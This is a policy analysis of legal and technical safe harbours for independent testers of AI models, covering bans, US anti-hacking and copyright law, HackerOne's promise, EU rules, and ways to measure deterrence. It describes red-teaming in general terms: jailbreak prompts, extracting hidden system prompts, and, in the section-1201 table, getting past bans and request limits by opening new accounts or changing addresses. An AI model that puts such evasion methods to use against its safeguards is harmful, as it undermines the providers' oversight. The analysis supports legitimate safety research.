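Under the legal safe harbour, a company would neither sue nor threaten to sue a tester who followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would waive any terms of service forbidding the research and treat the testing as authorised under American anti-hacking law. If someone else sued the tester, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. The safe harbour would not prevent criminal prosecution. Producing certain images is illegal in some places even for a red-teamer, and only a government can promise not to prosecute.

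The proposal's most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a tester acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. Under the proposal, testers would have to be able to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary.

In return, testers would take on duties familiar from security research. They would test only the systems that the rules cover and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. If they came across private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This fixed period favours testers more than the open-ended confidentiality in Anthropic's bounty rules.

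The technical safe harbour is harder to write because an automated system can suspend an account before anyone has considered the user's purpose. The company would therefore promise "all reasonable efforts" to avoid penalising good-faith research, and to reinstate accounts penalised by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the results might be bad for business. A post published by the Knight First Amendment Institute lists limits on how many requests a tester can send among the technical obstacles.

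Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways of recognising a good-faith tester. Universities, public bodies or non-profits could approve researchers in advance. Each institution would receive its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary between Meta and researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Alternatively, an AI company could review suspensions using published criteria and preferably an independent reviewer. The paper's appendix combines the two, with researchers registering a project in advance and appealing if something goes wrong.

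### A test of dangerous medical advice

Suppose a university pharmacologist wants to know how often a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. She registers the project with the chatbot's developer, giving the team's names, the account's access key, proof of affiliation and the study dates, March to May. The form also lists overdoses and self-harm as sensitive topics that the prompts will cover. Over three weeks she sends 1,500 prompts, some written as if by a suicidal person. An automated system then suspends the account.

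Under the appendix's scheme, someone at the company would compare the account with the registration, checking whether the university is on an agreed list of institutions, whether the prompts fit the registered topics and dates, and whether the researcher has broken the reporting rules, for example by publishing a flaw too early. If everything is in order, the account qualifies for an exemption and should reopen without an appeal. A company that still had concerns could keep the account closed but would have to give its reasons to the university or the project's supervisor.

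If 20 of the prompts asked how to get prescription drugs illegally, they might be part of the study or personal. If the researcher appealed, the reviewer would read those prompts alongside the registration and any flaws already reported. The company could also ask the head of the department whether the university stands by the work. Under the proposal, the reviewer would "ideally" be independent, so a company could follow the sketch and still decide the appeal itself.

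If the researcher wins, the company restores the account. The proposed text does not require it to delete the classifier's scores or refund lost credit, although the authors complain about suspensions without refunds. The appendix gives 30 days as an example of a fair time limit, but if the company updated the model during that month, the second half of the study might not be comparable with the first.

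Even a slow appeal could encourage testing if it were reliable. In the earlier freelancer example, a permanent ban cost $20,000 and an eleven-day ban cost $600. At the same daily rate, a 30-day ban would cost about $1,640. If nine in ten wrongly closed accounts reopened after 30 days, the average loss would be about $3,480. A tester with $500 to gain would then accept a perceived ban risk of about 14%, compared with 2.5% if no account ever reopened.

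This version of the technical safe harbour depends partly on who the testers are, unlike the legal one, which depends on what they do. A nurse who notices a dangerous answer at home and tries a few variations would get much less from it, because the company could immediately suspend the account of someone who had not registered. The proposal's main text would let anyone doing public-interest research appeal, but the appendix describes appeals only for people who registered. Southen, an artist who signed the paper without naming an institution, might not have qualified either.

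### Objections and replies

People who misuse a model could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on obeying the law and the reporting rules, so a false claim would fail on review. This answer works well for the legal promise, because the company could still sue an impostor later, but less well for accounts, since the impostor might keep using the model until the review.

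Safety testing can add risk, because a tester who gets a model to write working instructions for a weapon has created something that could leak. Klyman and colleagues go too far when they write that testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. Suppose 1,000 genuine researchers register, along with 20 impostors, and the universities catch 15 of the impostors. The risk from the remaining five is probably worth taking if they can ask only about medicine doses, but it may not be if they can ask about engineering a virus. The 2024 proposal would cover every kind of output that usage policies prohibit, but a company could reasonably offer the account protection for testing medical advice first and require closer supervision for testing that involves weapons.

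Companies also cannot tell what users intend, especially across millions of accounts. The registration scheme partly avoids this problem by comparing a tester's prompts with a written plan, which is much easier than guessing a motive. It also leaves vetting to institutions that know the testers. But a university that answers for misuse has its own reasons for caution and may turn down a legitimate project that sounds alarming, so that the university deters the research instead of the company. Longpre and colleagues worry that companies might choose only a few partners and leave out critical ones. They suggest that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers, help choose the partners.

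The authors expect partner institutions to help with outside reviews in exchange for wider access, but they don't estimate the cost. If each review took three hours at $100 an hour, 1,000 appeals from registered researchers would cost $300,000. Reviewing all 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 the same way would cost about $119 million. Limiting reviews to registered researchers keeps the scheme affordable, which is a serious argument for registration, but it also excludes the nurse.

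A company could also withdraw its promise. The proposal's models for its registration form included Twitter's 2021 programme for researchers, which the company had since shut down. Brundage and colleagues propose that developers, without waiting for a law, put the promise in a contract that explicitly permits testing and commits them not to retaliate. Testers could enforce such a contract, but the company could still change the terms for future work.

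It therefore matters how a policy change treats testing already under way. Under its May 2026 bounty rules, Anthropic judges already disclosed vulnerabilities by the policy in force before a change. Someone who has tested for six weeks but not yet reported anything gets no such assurance. A better promise would protect any test that began under the old rules. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit with a member among the 23 authors, argues that even voluntary policies have some value because they give companies a chance to learn how to turn reports into fixes.

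Longpre and colleagues wrote that their proposal needed a fuller debate with its critics and more evidence about its effects. A trial at one company that included some subjects and left out others could supply some of that evidence.

### The open letter

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter that the authors published alongside the paper. The letter, as quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), asked for a legal safe harbour and for "more equitable access", with independent reviewers assessing researchers' applications, to protect rule-abiding research from account suspensions.

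In a June 2024 memo, Klyman and colleagues reported that some companies liked the safe harbour proposal, but many legal teams were wary and several companies had indicated they would not change until a government compelled them. They therefore asked Congress to protect researchers by law and to extend a Defense Department bug bounty to unsafe model behaviour.

The argument soon appeared in other policy documents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) endorses the comparison with security research and cites "prior work" as documenting that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening bans. The sentence it quotes is the opening of Klyman and colleagues' memo, so the report adds support for the proposal but no new evidence of deterrence. A February 2025 Stanford HAI brief by six of the original authors found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection,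 but it appears to rely on the 2024 comparison of seven companies.

### A standard flaw report

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by a larger group of 34 authors, addresses what happens after a tester finds a flaw. It repeats the call for protection and proposes a standard flaw report, a notice that a model behaves harmfully. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They write that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem.

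On the report form, the tester states which system they used and when, what went wrong, how to reproduce it and which policy the output violates. For harmful answers, the tester is also meant to report how often they occur. If the pharmacologist asked the same kind of question 200 times and got 14 dangerous answers, the rate would be 7%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 4% to 11%. This is much more useful to a developer than a single screenshot, but the tester has to send many more suspicious prompts to get it, which increases the chance of a ban.

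The form would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to every affected developer and set a date for publication. Each developer would also let people report anonymously. Anonymity would reassure someone who fears publicity, but a developer that stores conversations might still find their account by searching for the prompts and times in the report.

Longpre and Appel proposed protecting testers from legal action unless there was evidence that they had broken the rules, which would put the burden of proof on the company. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the group also wanted protection from punitive account bans. The 34 authors included people from Google, Microsoft and HackerOne, though their participation did not commit their employers to anything. Longpre and Appel list no authors affiliated with OpenAI or Anthropic.

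A working version of the form followed in mid-2026. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a survey of 12 existing reporting systems and an open-source tool that drew on advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, write that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Their form has six required fields and up to 30 optional ones, and it prepares one report for everyone affected. It does not accept sexual images of children, which can be illegal to hold or send for any reason, and directs people to the authorities instead.

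When the tool launched in July, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, but Zhu and colleagues do not name either as a recipient. The tool reduces the time it takes to report, which raises the benefit B in the simple model, but it does not change q, the perceived risk of a ban.

### HackerOne's safe harbour, clause by clause

On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies on its bug bounty platform can adopt. Its guidance to companies lists the 2025 paper and Klyman and colleagues' memo among the recommendations it follows. The full text is a short document titled *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*.

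It begins by authorising good-faith AI research and protecting it from legal action by the company. The protection applies to research on the company's own AI systems that the tester has "reported to us while this program is active". That wording suits a tester who has found a flaw, but if the pharmacologist sent 1,500 prompts and got only safe answers, there might be nothing to report. The text leaves it unclear whether the protection would still apply.

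The company also exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or usage policies that would interfere with it. It promises not to sue testers or "report" them, even if they bypass technical protections. The text does not define "report", but the most natural reading includes reporting them to the police. This goes beyond the 2024 proposal, and it could matter to someone whose test prompts imitate a violent person, because OpenAI passes some conversations on to the police. If a third party sues, the company will confirm on request that the research was in good faith, as far as it has the information.

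HackerOne's definition of good-faith research covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so dangerous medical advice clearly qualifies. Older promises are often narrower. IBM (2025), for example, protects only research into security flaws. But HackerOne also requires testers to use their results mainly to improve the safety or security of the AI system or its users. Southen's work on copied images might not qualify, because it mostly protects artists.

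The text then gives examples of conduct that may not count as good faith, including withholding a finding until the company pays, causing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying a model to build a competing product. The promise also excludes systems that don't belong to the company making it. If a hospital adopted the promise for a chatbot that runs on Claude, the hospital could not sue the pharmacologist for testing it, but the promise would not bind Anthropic.

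HackerOne has written a legal safe harbour but not a technical one, because the text does not mention suspending, closing or restoring accounts. A tester could fairly argue that a company that has waived its usage policy has no grounds for a ban, but the waiver is limited. A classifier would still flag the tester's prompts, and the company has not promised to reopen any account.

In separate guidance, HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to remove protection retroactively. It says the two sides should look to best practice if they disagree. These principles are right, but HackerOne wrote them for security research and names no one to settle a dispute. A tester may also find them hard to enforce because they are not in the promise itself.

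### Which AI developers have adopted it

HackerOne applies its older safe harbour for security research to new programmes by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Once a company has opted in, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, which makes a sudden withdrawal a little harder. Opting in does not change what a bounty covers, so a company could display the AI safe harbour badge and still refuse to pay for jailbreaks.

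HackerOne's announcement names no company that had adopted the promise. It lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, which does not mean Anthropic had adopted the promise. HackerOne's records show no AI safe harbour for Anthropic's public bounty in May 2026 or for the older disclosure programme that Anthropic closed that month. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's questions for *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Other developers may have adopted the promise since, but these sources contain no evidence that any leading developer has.

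### Anthropic and OpenAI since the 2024 comparison

Anthropic has changed most on appeals. Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process there in 2024, but the company now has one and overturns some bans. Its legal promise has barely changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", and the May 2026 bounty rules kept that exclusion and left Anthropic as the sole judge of good faith.

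In March 2026 OpenAI expanded the range of flaws that outsiders can report for a reward, launching a public bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Yet its late-2025 usage policies prohibited "unsolicited safety testing", which describes most of the work the 2024 proposal was meant to protect. The research exemption that OpenAI added in 2024 was part of a legal safe harbour, so a tester it covered could still lose their account.

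The pharmacologist would be better off with Anthropic now than in 2024, because a user whose account is wrongly closed can appeal, although Anthropic would still decide the appeal.

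## The law on outside testing of AI systems

A company can promise not to sue a tester, but it cannot stop a prosecutor or another company from taking legal action. In the United States, testers worry most about two federal laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main law against hacking, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. People who look for security flaws have some protection under both laws, but people who test a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice have much less.

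### Hacking law and the Justice Department's policy

The CFAA makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorised access. Companies can also sue under it if they have lost enough money. Researchers long feared that breaking a website's terms of service could count as exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court reduced this risk in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer had looked up a number plate in a police database for money. The Court held that he broke his department's rules but not the CFAA, because he had the right to use the database.

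On that reading, someone who types a jailbreak into ChatGPT's ordinary chat box is probably not hacking, even though OpenAI's rules prohibit it. The answer is less clear if the prompt makes the model reveal something the company has closed off, such as another customer's data. The court also did not decide whether a contract can limit access or only a technical barrier can.

A ban increases a tester's legal risk. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to Power Ventures, a company that collected Facebook data with users' permission, and blocked its internet addresses. Power Ventures carried on, and in 2016 a federal appeals court held that its continued access was without authorisation. A banned tester who opens a second account may run a similar risk, especially if the company has told them in writing to stay away.

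In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Its policy defines this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way that avoids harm, and using the results mainly to make that type of system or its users safer. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify. The policy is only an instruction to federal prosecutors, so a later administration could withdraw it. It does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing.

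The policy may not cover much AI testing either. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI, but had received no further guidance when it launched its own safe harbour in January 2026. The department had seemed sympathetic. In April 2024 the head of its computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office to stress the value of AI safety research, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy later reported that the department was exploring CFAA protection for people who disclose AI flaws.

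### Who asked for a copyright exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register recommends an exemption only when most of the evidence supports it, according to the 2024 rule (U.S. Copyright Office (2024)).

An existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but only if the researcher lawfully acquired the device or has permission from the system's owner or operator. The researcher who took apart his own Samsung television's software could at least try to rely on that exemption. Someone who tests ChatGPT is using OpenAI's computers, usually without permission to test them.

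In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne and two policy groups, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy, asked the Office to include other harmful outputs, such as sexual images. A group of academics, including several people behind the 2024 safe harbour proposal, supported the request. Cohen's *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner's Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming* quotes a letter in which Senator Mark Warner called such research essential to public safety.

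The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) reports what the supporters said about chilling effects. The academics wrote that the risk of losing an account "by itself may dissuade researchers" who depend on it for other work, and that possible legal consequences made this worse. The Hacking Policy Council wrote that researchers feared legal trouble and suspension without a chance to appeal.

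The opponents were an association of app developers, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of creative industries. They objected that the exemption could cover any computer running AI, including disc players, and so help people break copy protection. Their second argument, which largely decided the outcome, was that the companies' terms of service were stopping the researchers, not copyright law.

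### Why the Copyright Office said no

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But the petitioners also had to show that they could do the research if section 1201 did not prevent it. Perlmutter concluded that they could not, because the AI companies would still control the models and accounts. The academics had said that the risk to accounts alone might deter people, which supported her conclusion.

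Perlmutter also doubted that section 1201 applied to the testing. Under this law, a technical measure counts as a lock only if people must apply "information, or a process or a treatment" to gain access, as they do with a password. The Office considered three barriers that testers face.

| Barrier | How testers get past it | Why section 1201 probably does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account login | Open a new account after a ban, or use a colleague's | The tester enters valid login details, which most district courts do not treat as bypassing a lock |
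| Limit on the number of requests | Wait longer between requests, or change internet addresses | The limit requires users to hold back, not to enter anything, and waiting is closer to compliance |
| Safeguards against harmful answers | Write a jailbreak prompt | Countless prompts get through without any key, and the system appears to process a jailbreak like any other prompt |

Breaking into the login system would be different, but nobody had proposed that.

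The Office must consult NTIA, whose working group surveyed security researchers in 2015. NTIA supported an exemption. It agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and request limits, but argued that a jailbreak does bypass a lock if it makes a model reveal a system prompt that the company trained it to keep hidden. The argument is stronger here than for most jailbreaks because the tester obtains text that the company wrote and concealed, while someone who asks for dangerous advice gets a new answer.

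NTIA also believed the academics who said that section 1201 deterred them independently of any ban. It reasoned that breaking a contract may have milder consequences for a researcher than breaking a federal law, so section 1201 can add to researchers' fear even where the terms of service already prohibit the test. In the simple model of B, q and L, section 1201 would increase the loss L. Perlmutter replied that the supporters had not named any research dropped because of section 1201.

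Perlmutter's demand for examples is reasonable for deciding whether to change a rule, but it is a poor test of whether people are afraid. She looked for "an objective basis for fearing" liability, while a chilling effect requires only that people believe they could be liable. Researchers may abandon a project because of a law that does not apply to it. An exemption might have reassured them, but it could also have frightened others because, as Perlmutter warned, exempting some tests might imply that all the rest were illegal.

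The Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation in full in October 2024, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that Perlmutter thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with the problem.

### Why some called it a partial win

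Supporters of the exemption welcomed the reasons for the refusal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that AI red-teamers had "cause to celebrate", because a researcher may now have grounds to call a company's threat under section 1201 baseless. Cohen wrote in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the ruling had "lessened legal risk".

The ruling probably helps, but less than an exemption would have. The Center says the Office clarified that common testing techniques do not violate section 1201, but Perlmutter's wording is more cautious. She found a violation unlikely on the evidence she had, which she called thin in places, and a court with better evidence could decide otherwise. The Center also warns that breaking encryption to study an AI system for purposes other than security is probably still illegal.

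The Office also noted that it did not condone opening new accounts after a ban. The Power Ventures case suggests that testers who do so could face a claim under the CFAA even if they haven't violated copyright law.

### The 2027 round

On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The exemption for security research should therefore continue through the next period, which runs from October 2027 to October 2030.

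The Office has grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions, along with the disputed medical one, into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investors' newsletter, names six of the classes: captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, two for video games, and repair. None of the six concerns AI testing.

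In 2024 Perlmutter invited AI researchers to return with evidence that section 1201 was harming their work. The deadline for new petitions was 24 August 2026. Unless one of the other four classes covers AI research, testers will have to wait until 2030 for an exemption.

### Security flaws and harmful answers

The Justice Department's policy and the copyright exemption both protect the search for security flaws, so they may not cover testers who find other dangerous behavior. Suppose one tester gets a hospital's chatbot to reveal another patient's records, and a second gets it to recommend a fatal dose of a common medicine. The first has clearly found a security flaw. The second finding may be more urgent, but that tester has not broken into anything or found a way for an attacker to do so.

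The same uncertainty affects tests for discrimination, false statements and sexual images of real people. In the 2024 proceeding, NTIA argued that a biased or otherwise harmful output could itself count as a "security flaw or vulnerability" because correcting it would improve the system's "security or safety". Perlmutter declined to interpret the exemption this way. Nobody had formally asked to expand it, and most testers of online chatbots would still have lacked the required permission from the operator.

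The gap in the Justice Department's policy against prosecution may matter little to someone who only types questions, because under *Van Buren* asking a chatbot about medicine doses is probably not a crime. It matters more when a study requires extra accounts, large-scale automated collection or access to hidden parts of the system. A security researcher who did any of these things could point to the policy, but a researcher studying racial bias in the same way could not be sure that it applied.

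Legal protection is also uneven for those who report flaws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave organisations broad protection from liability when they share information for cybersecurity purposes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that they lack equally clear protection when they share information about other kinds of AI flaws. For example, if five companies' models all recommend the same fatal dose of a drug, a research group that warns all five has less clear legal protection than one that warns them about a shared software bug.

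### Testing for child-abuse images

The Hacking Policy Council included synthetic child-abuse material among the harms that researchers should be able to test for. This is the hardest case because producing the evidence can itself be a serious crime, and a copyright exemption would not have changed that.

US federal law prohibits making or possessing sexual images of children, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. As of 2025, the main federal statutes had no exception for red-teaming. They offer a narrow defence to people who possess fewer than three such images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police, but it does not cover making the images. The defence suits someone who comes across an image by accident, but not someone measuring how often a model fails. In the earlier example of a flaw report, 200 prompts produced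 14 dangerous answers. An image generator with the same failure rate would leave the tester with 14 illegal images.

Online services must also report apparent child-abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. A company that had adopted a voluntary safe harbour, such as HackerOne's promise not to report testers, would still have to report this material.

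Testers can look for indirect evidence by searching a model's training data for known abuse images or checking whether the model can make sexual images at all. A model that cannot make sexual images is unlikely to produce abuse images. If it can make them, indirect tests do not show whether its safeguards would stop a determined offender, which is what a company most needs to know before release.

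In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise selected testers, such as AI developers and child-protection charities, to check whether models can produce child-abuse images. Authorised testers would not commit an offence by running these checks. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

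Authorisation leaves out independent testers. This is a serious drawback in most fields, but it is easier to defend here because the images are harmful in themselves, a few specialist teams could test the main models, and a general exception for good-faith research would give offenders an obvious excuse. The restriction still burdens ordinary users who come across such an image, because they cannot safely keep a copy as proof. They need a way to report it without one.

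### Evaluators and whistleblowers in the European Union

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to these models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, and to publish the criteria for choosing them. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure,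 which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

Closing an account is the most obvious form of technical retaliation, so this comes closer than anything in American law to the technical safe harbour proposed in 2024. But it protects far fewer people, because the company chooses the evaluators and the code concerns large-scale "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. A pharmacologist with an ordinary account who studies medicine doses would probably fall outside it on both counts.

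EU whistleblower law protects outside testers who report a breach of the law only if they learned about it through their work. The 2019 directive covers employees, contractors, volunteers and job applicants, among others, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act itself. An evaluator hired by Anthropic could qualify, but a nurse who got a dangerous answer from Claude at home probably could not, because she found it as a customer.

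American measures also focus on people inside AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI dangers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. Both could help insiders expose more flaws, but neither would protect an outsider who finds the same flaws with an ordinary account.

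### Whether a company may close the account

None of these laws settles whether a company may close an independent tester's account. The Justice Department can decline to prosecute the tester, and a copyright exemption can remove one ground for a lawsuit, but the company can still end the contract. The EU code restricts this for evaluators a signatory has selected, and employment protections do not help testers who have never worked for the company.

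The 2024 copyright proceeding included a documented example of account suspensions limiting research. *Masterkey*, a paper on jailbreaks, found that Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts to jailbreak its chatbot Ernie. The researchers left Ernie out of the main study, partly for this reason and partly because Baidu had built it mainly for use in Chinese. They ran only a smaller experiment on it, limited by the cap on requests and the risk of suspension. They reported no such trouble when testing OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots.

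Perlmutter accepted this as some evidence that account controls had harmed research, but found nothing to connect the harm to section 1201. Her legal conclusion is sound, but it means the Copyright Office had no power to remove the clearest example of a deterrent in the proceeding.

She was less persuaded by the case of Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, because he opened two more accounts and finished his project. His case shows that a ban does not necessarily end a study, but other people might have stopped after their first ban to save money or to avoid a claim under the CFAA.

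Lawmakers could give good-faith testers a right to keep their accounts. Perlmutter raised a fair objection to forcing companies to host unwanted tests, since running a large model costs money and heavy testing could make it harder to offer free or cheap services. A narrower right would avoid most of this problem. Testers would keep their accounts on the same terms as other paying customers, including the usual limits on requests, and a company could still close an account if an independent reviewer found that the testing was not in good faith.

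## How to measure deterrence

The Copyright Office rejected the 2024 exemption partly because its supporters did not name any research that people had dropped because of section 1201. Projects that nobody starts leave few traces, so researchers have to look for deterrence by comparing months, places, groups of users or lists of flaws. They have five main study designs, some of which need data that only an AI company has.

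### Before and after a policy starts

Suppose an AI company announces that it will suspend accounts for trying to get past its safeguards, and a researcher has monthly counts of flaw reports from before and after. An interrupted time series, the design that Penney used for Wikipedia, estimates how far reports dropped at the announcement and whether their trend changed:

Y = a + b·t + c·Post + d·(t − T)·Post

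Y is the number of reports in month t, and T is the month when the policy starts. Post is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The coefficient a is the starting level, b is the monthly trend before the policy, c is the jump when the policy starts, and d is the change in trend.

With the invented values a = 200, b = 2, c = −30, d = −3 and T = 12, the company would have received 200 + 2 × 18 = 236 reports in month 18 if the old trend had continued. Under the policy, it receives 236 − 30 − 3 × 6 = 188. The loss grows from 30 reports in the first month of the policy to 48 six months later.

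Some researchers write the last term with t instead of (t − T). Wang, Nonzee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses*, show that both versions fit the same lines, but that c then measures the gap between the lines at month 0, long before the policy. In the example c would be +6, which a careless reader could report as a small rise. They illustrate the problem with a 2005 ban on indoor smoking in Sicily, where the immediate drop in acute heart episodes was statistically significant but the coefficient that people tend to mistake for it was not.

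An interrupted time series does not separate a policy's effects from those of anything else that happened at the same time. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) write in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* that the design suits measures that began at a clearly defined point. Claude Fable 5 would be a poor subject because its safeguards were in place at launch, so there are no earlier months to compare, and they changed within weeks.

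A company can run this analysis on its own records, and outsiders can run it when the activity is public. In *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, Matias, Mou and colleagues (2023) used their own monitoring software to follow Twitter accounts that had been through automated copyright enforcement. On average, the accounts posted less afterwards, and their daily posting, which had been rising, began to fall. A 2020 version of the study by Matias and colleagues covered 9,818 accounts and about 5.2 million tweets. People may be more likely to receive a copyright notice during a burst of posting, in which case their posting would fall somewhat even without the notice. Comparing them with similar accounts that received no notice makes a study like this more convincing.

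Outsiders can't observe private chatbot conversations. They could count public write-ups of jailbreaks before and after a policy change, but this would miss testers who report only to the company.

### Comparing places with and without the policy

A company that introduces a policy in some countries first creates a comparison group. Suppose that flaw reports per 10,000 relevant sessions (say, those about security or medicine) fall from 12 to 9 where the policy starts and from 11 to 10.5 elsewhere. Difference in differences subtracts the second change from the first:

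(9 − 12) − (10.5 − 11) = −2.5

The estimated effect is 2.5 fewer reports per 10,000 sessions, or 21% of the starting rate of 12. The calculation removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new model or a holiday. It assumes that reports in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Researchers can partly check this by comparing how reports changed in the two groups in earlier months.

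News about bans weakens the comparison because it also reaches people elsewhere. If reports elsewhere would have risen to 11.5 but were only 10.5 because people read about the new policy, the true effect is −3.5. The calculation gives −2.5, which misses almost a third of the effect.

Flaw reports are also rare, so the estimate needs a lot of data. With 50,000 sessions in each group and period, each of the four rates comes from only about 45 to 60 reports, and an effect of −2.5 could easily be due to chance. With a million sessions in each, the margin of error shrinks to about ±1.3, assuming the reports are independent.

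The rate also leaves out testers who quit, because they no longer contribute sessions or reports, so the company should compare total reports too.

According to *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026), the most popular method of estimating a policy's effect can go wrong when the policy is rolled out in stages, because it compares places that are just getting the policy with places that already have it. For example, country A gets the policy in January and country B in July. Over the summer, A's rate falls from 10 to 8 reports per 10,000 sessions as fear spreads, while B's falls from 12 to 11. Compared with A, the policy seems to have added one report per 10,000 sessions in B, although it reduced reports in both countries.

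Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, reanalysed 1,430 results from 116 economics papers to check how often this matters. Between 12% and 15% of the estimates changed sign under newer methods, which compare only against places the policy has not yet reached. Much of that was noise, and only 3% to 4% of estimates both changed sign and differed significantly. The newer methods were less precise, with margins of error 9% or 40% larger on average, depending on the method. For a rollout in a handful of countries, running both kinds of analysis would be sensible. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) is a practical guide to the choices involved.

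A company has the session counts this design needs. Outside researchers could run it only if the company published monthly counts of reports and sessions for each country.

### Randomly assigned notices

A company could get the clearest evidence by showing a notice to randomly chosen users, then counting flaw reports from those who saw it and those who didn't. Because the users are chosen at random, a large enough difference between the groups must come from the notice.

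Suppose 2.0% of users without a notice report a flaw within six months, and the company wants to detect a fall to 1.6% among users who see a reminder about monitoring. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (the study's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the notice does nothing. The number of users needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.020 × 0.980 + 0.016 × 0.984] ÷ (0.020 − 0.016)²

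or about 17,300. The company would expect about 346 reports from one group and 277 from the other. If a fifth of users overlooked the notice, the difference would shrink to 0.32 percentage points and each group would need about 27,700 people.

A reporting rate of 2% may be realistic for people who test models regularly. If only 0.02% of ordinary users report anything, detecting the same proportional fall takes about 1.8 million people per group, which only a large AI company could manage. A university could instead plant a harmful answer in a simulated chatbot and count how many participants press the report button. Detecting a fall from 40% to 34% would take about 1,000 people per group. Participants have no real account to lose in a simulation, but the researchers could give each person $10 and warn some that they would lose it if suspended.

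A test of a safe-harbour notice has to separate the effect of its promise from the effect of its invitation to report. If the notice says "report harmful answers, and we will not close your account for good-faith testing", reports may rise just because people learn that they can report. One group should therefore see only the invitation, and another should see both the invitation and the promise. The company would also have to keep the promise, because otherwise testers who relied on it could lose their accounts.

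Like the Swiss experiment on data collection, this one can measure only the effect of a reminder, not how people would behave without any monitoring. Users may also learn about the other version from one another, especially within a company or a laboratory. Assigning whole organisations to one version or the other limits this problem but requires more users, because colleagues tend to behave alike.

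Festic and colleagues gave each person both versions at different times, so they did not need separate groups. This design makes good use of a small sample, but it is better suited to short-lived reactions. A tester who saw a warning on Monday would still remember it on Thursday, so the days without a warning would show some of its effect.

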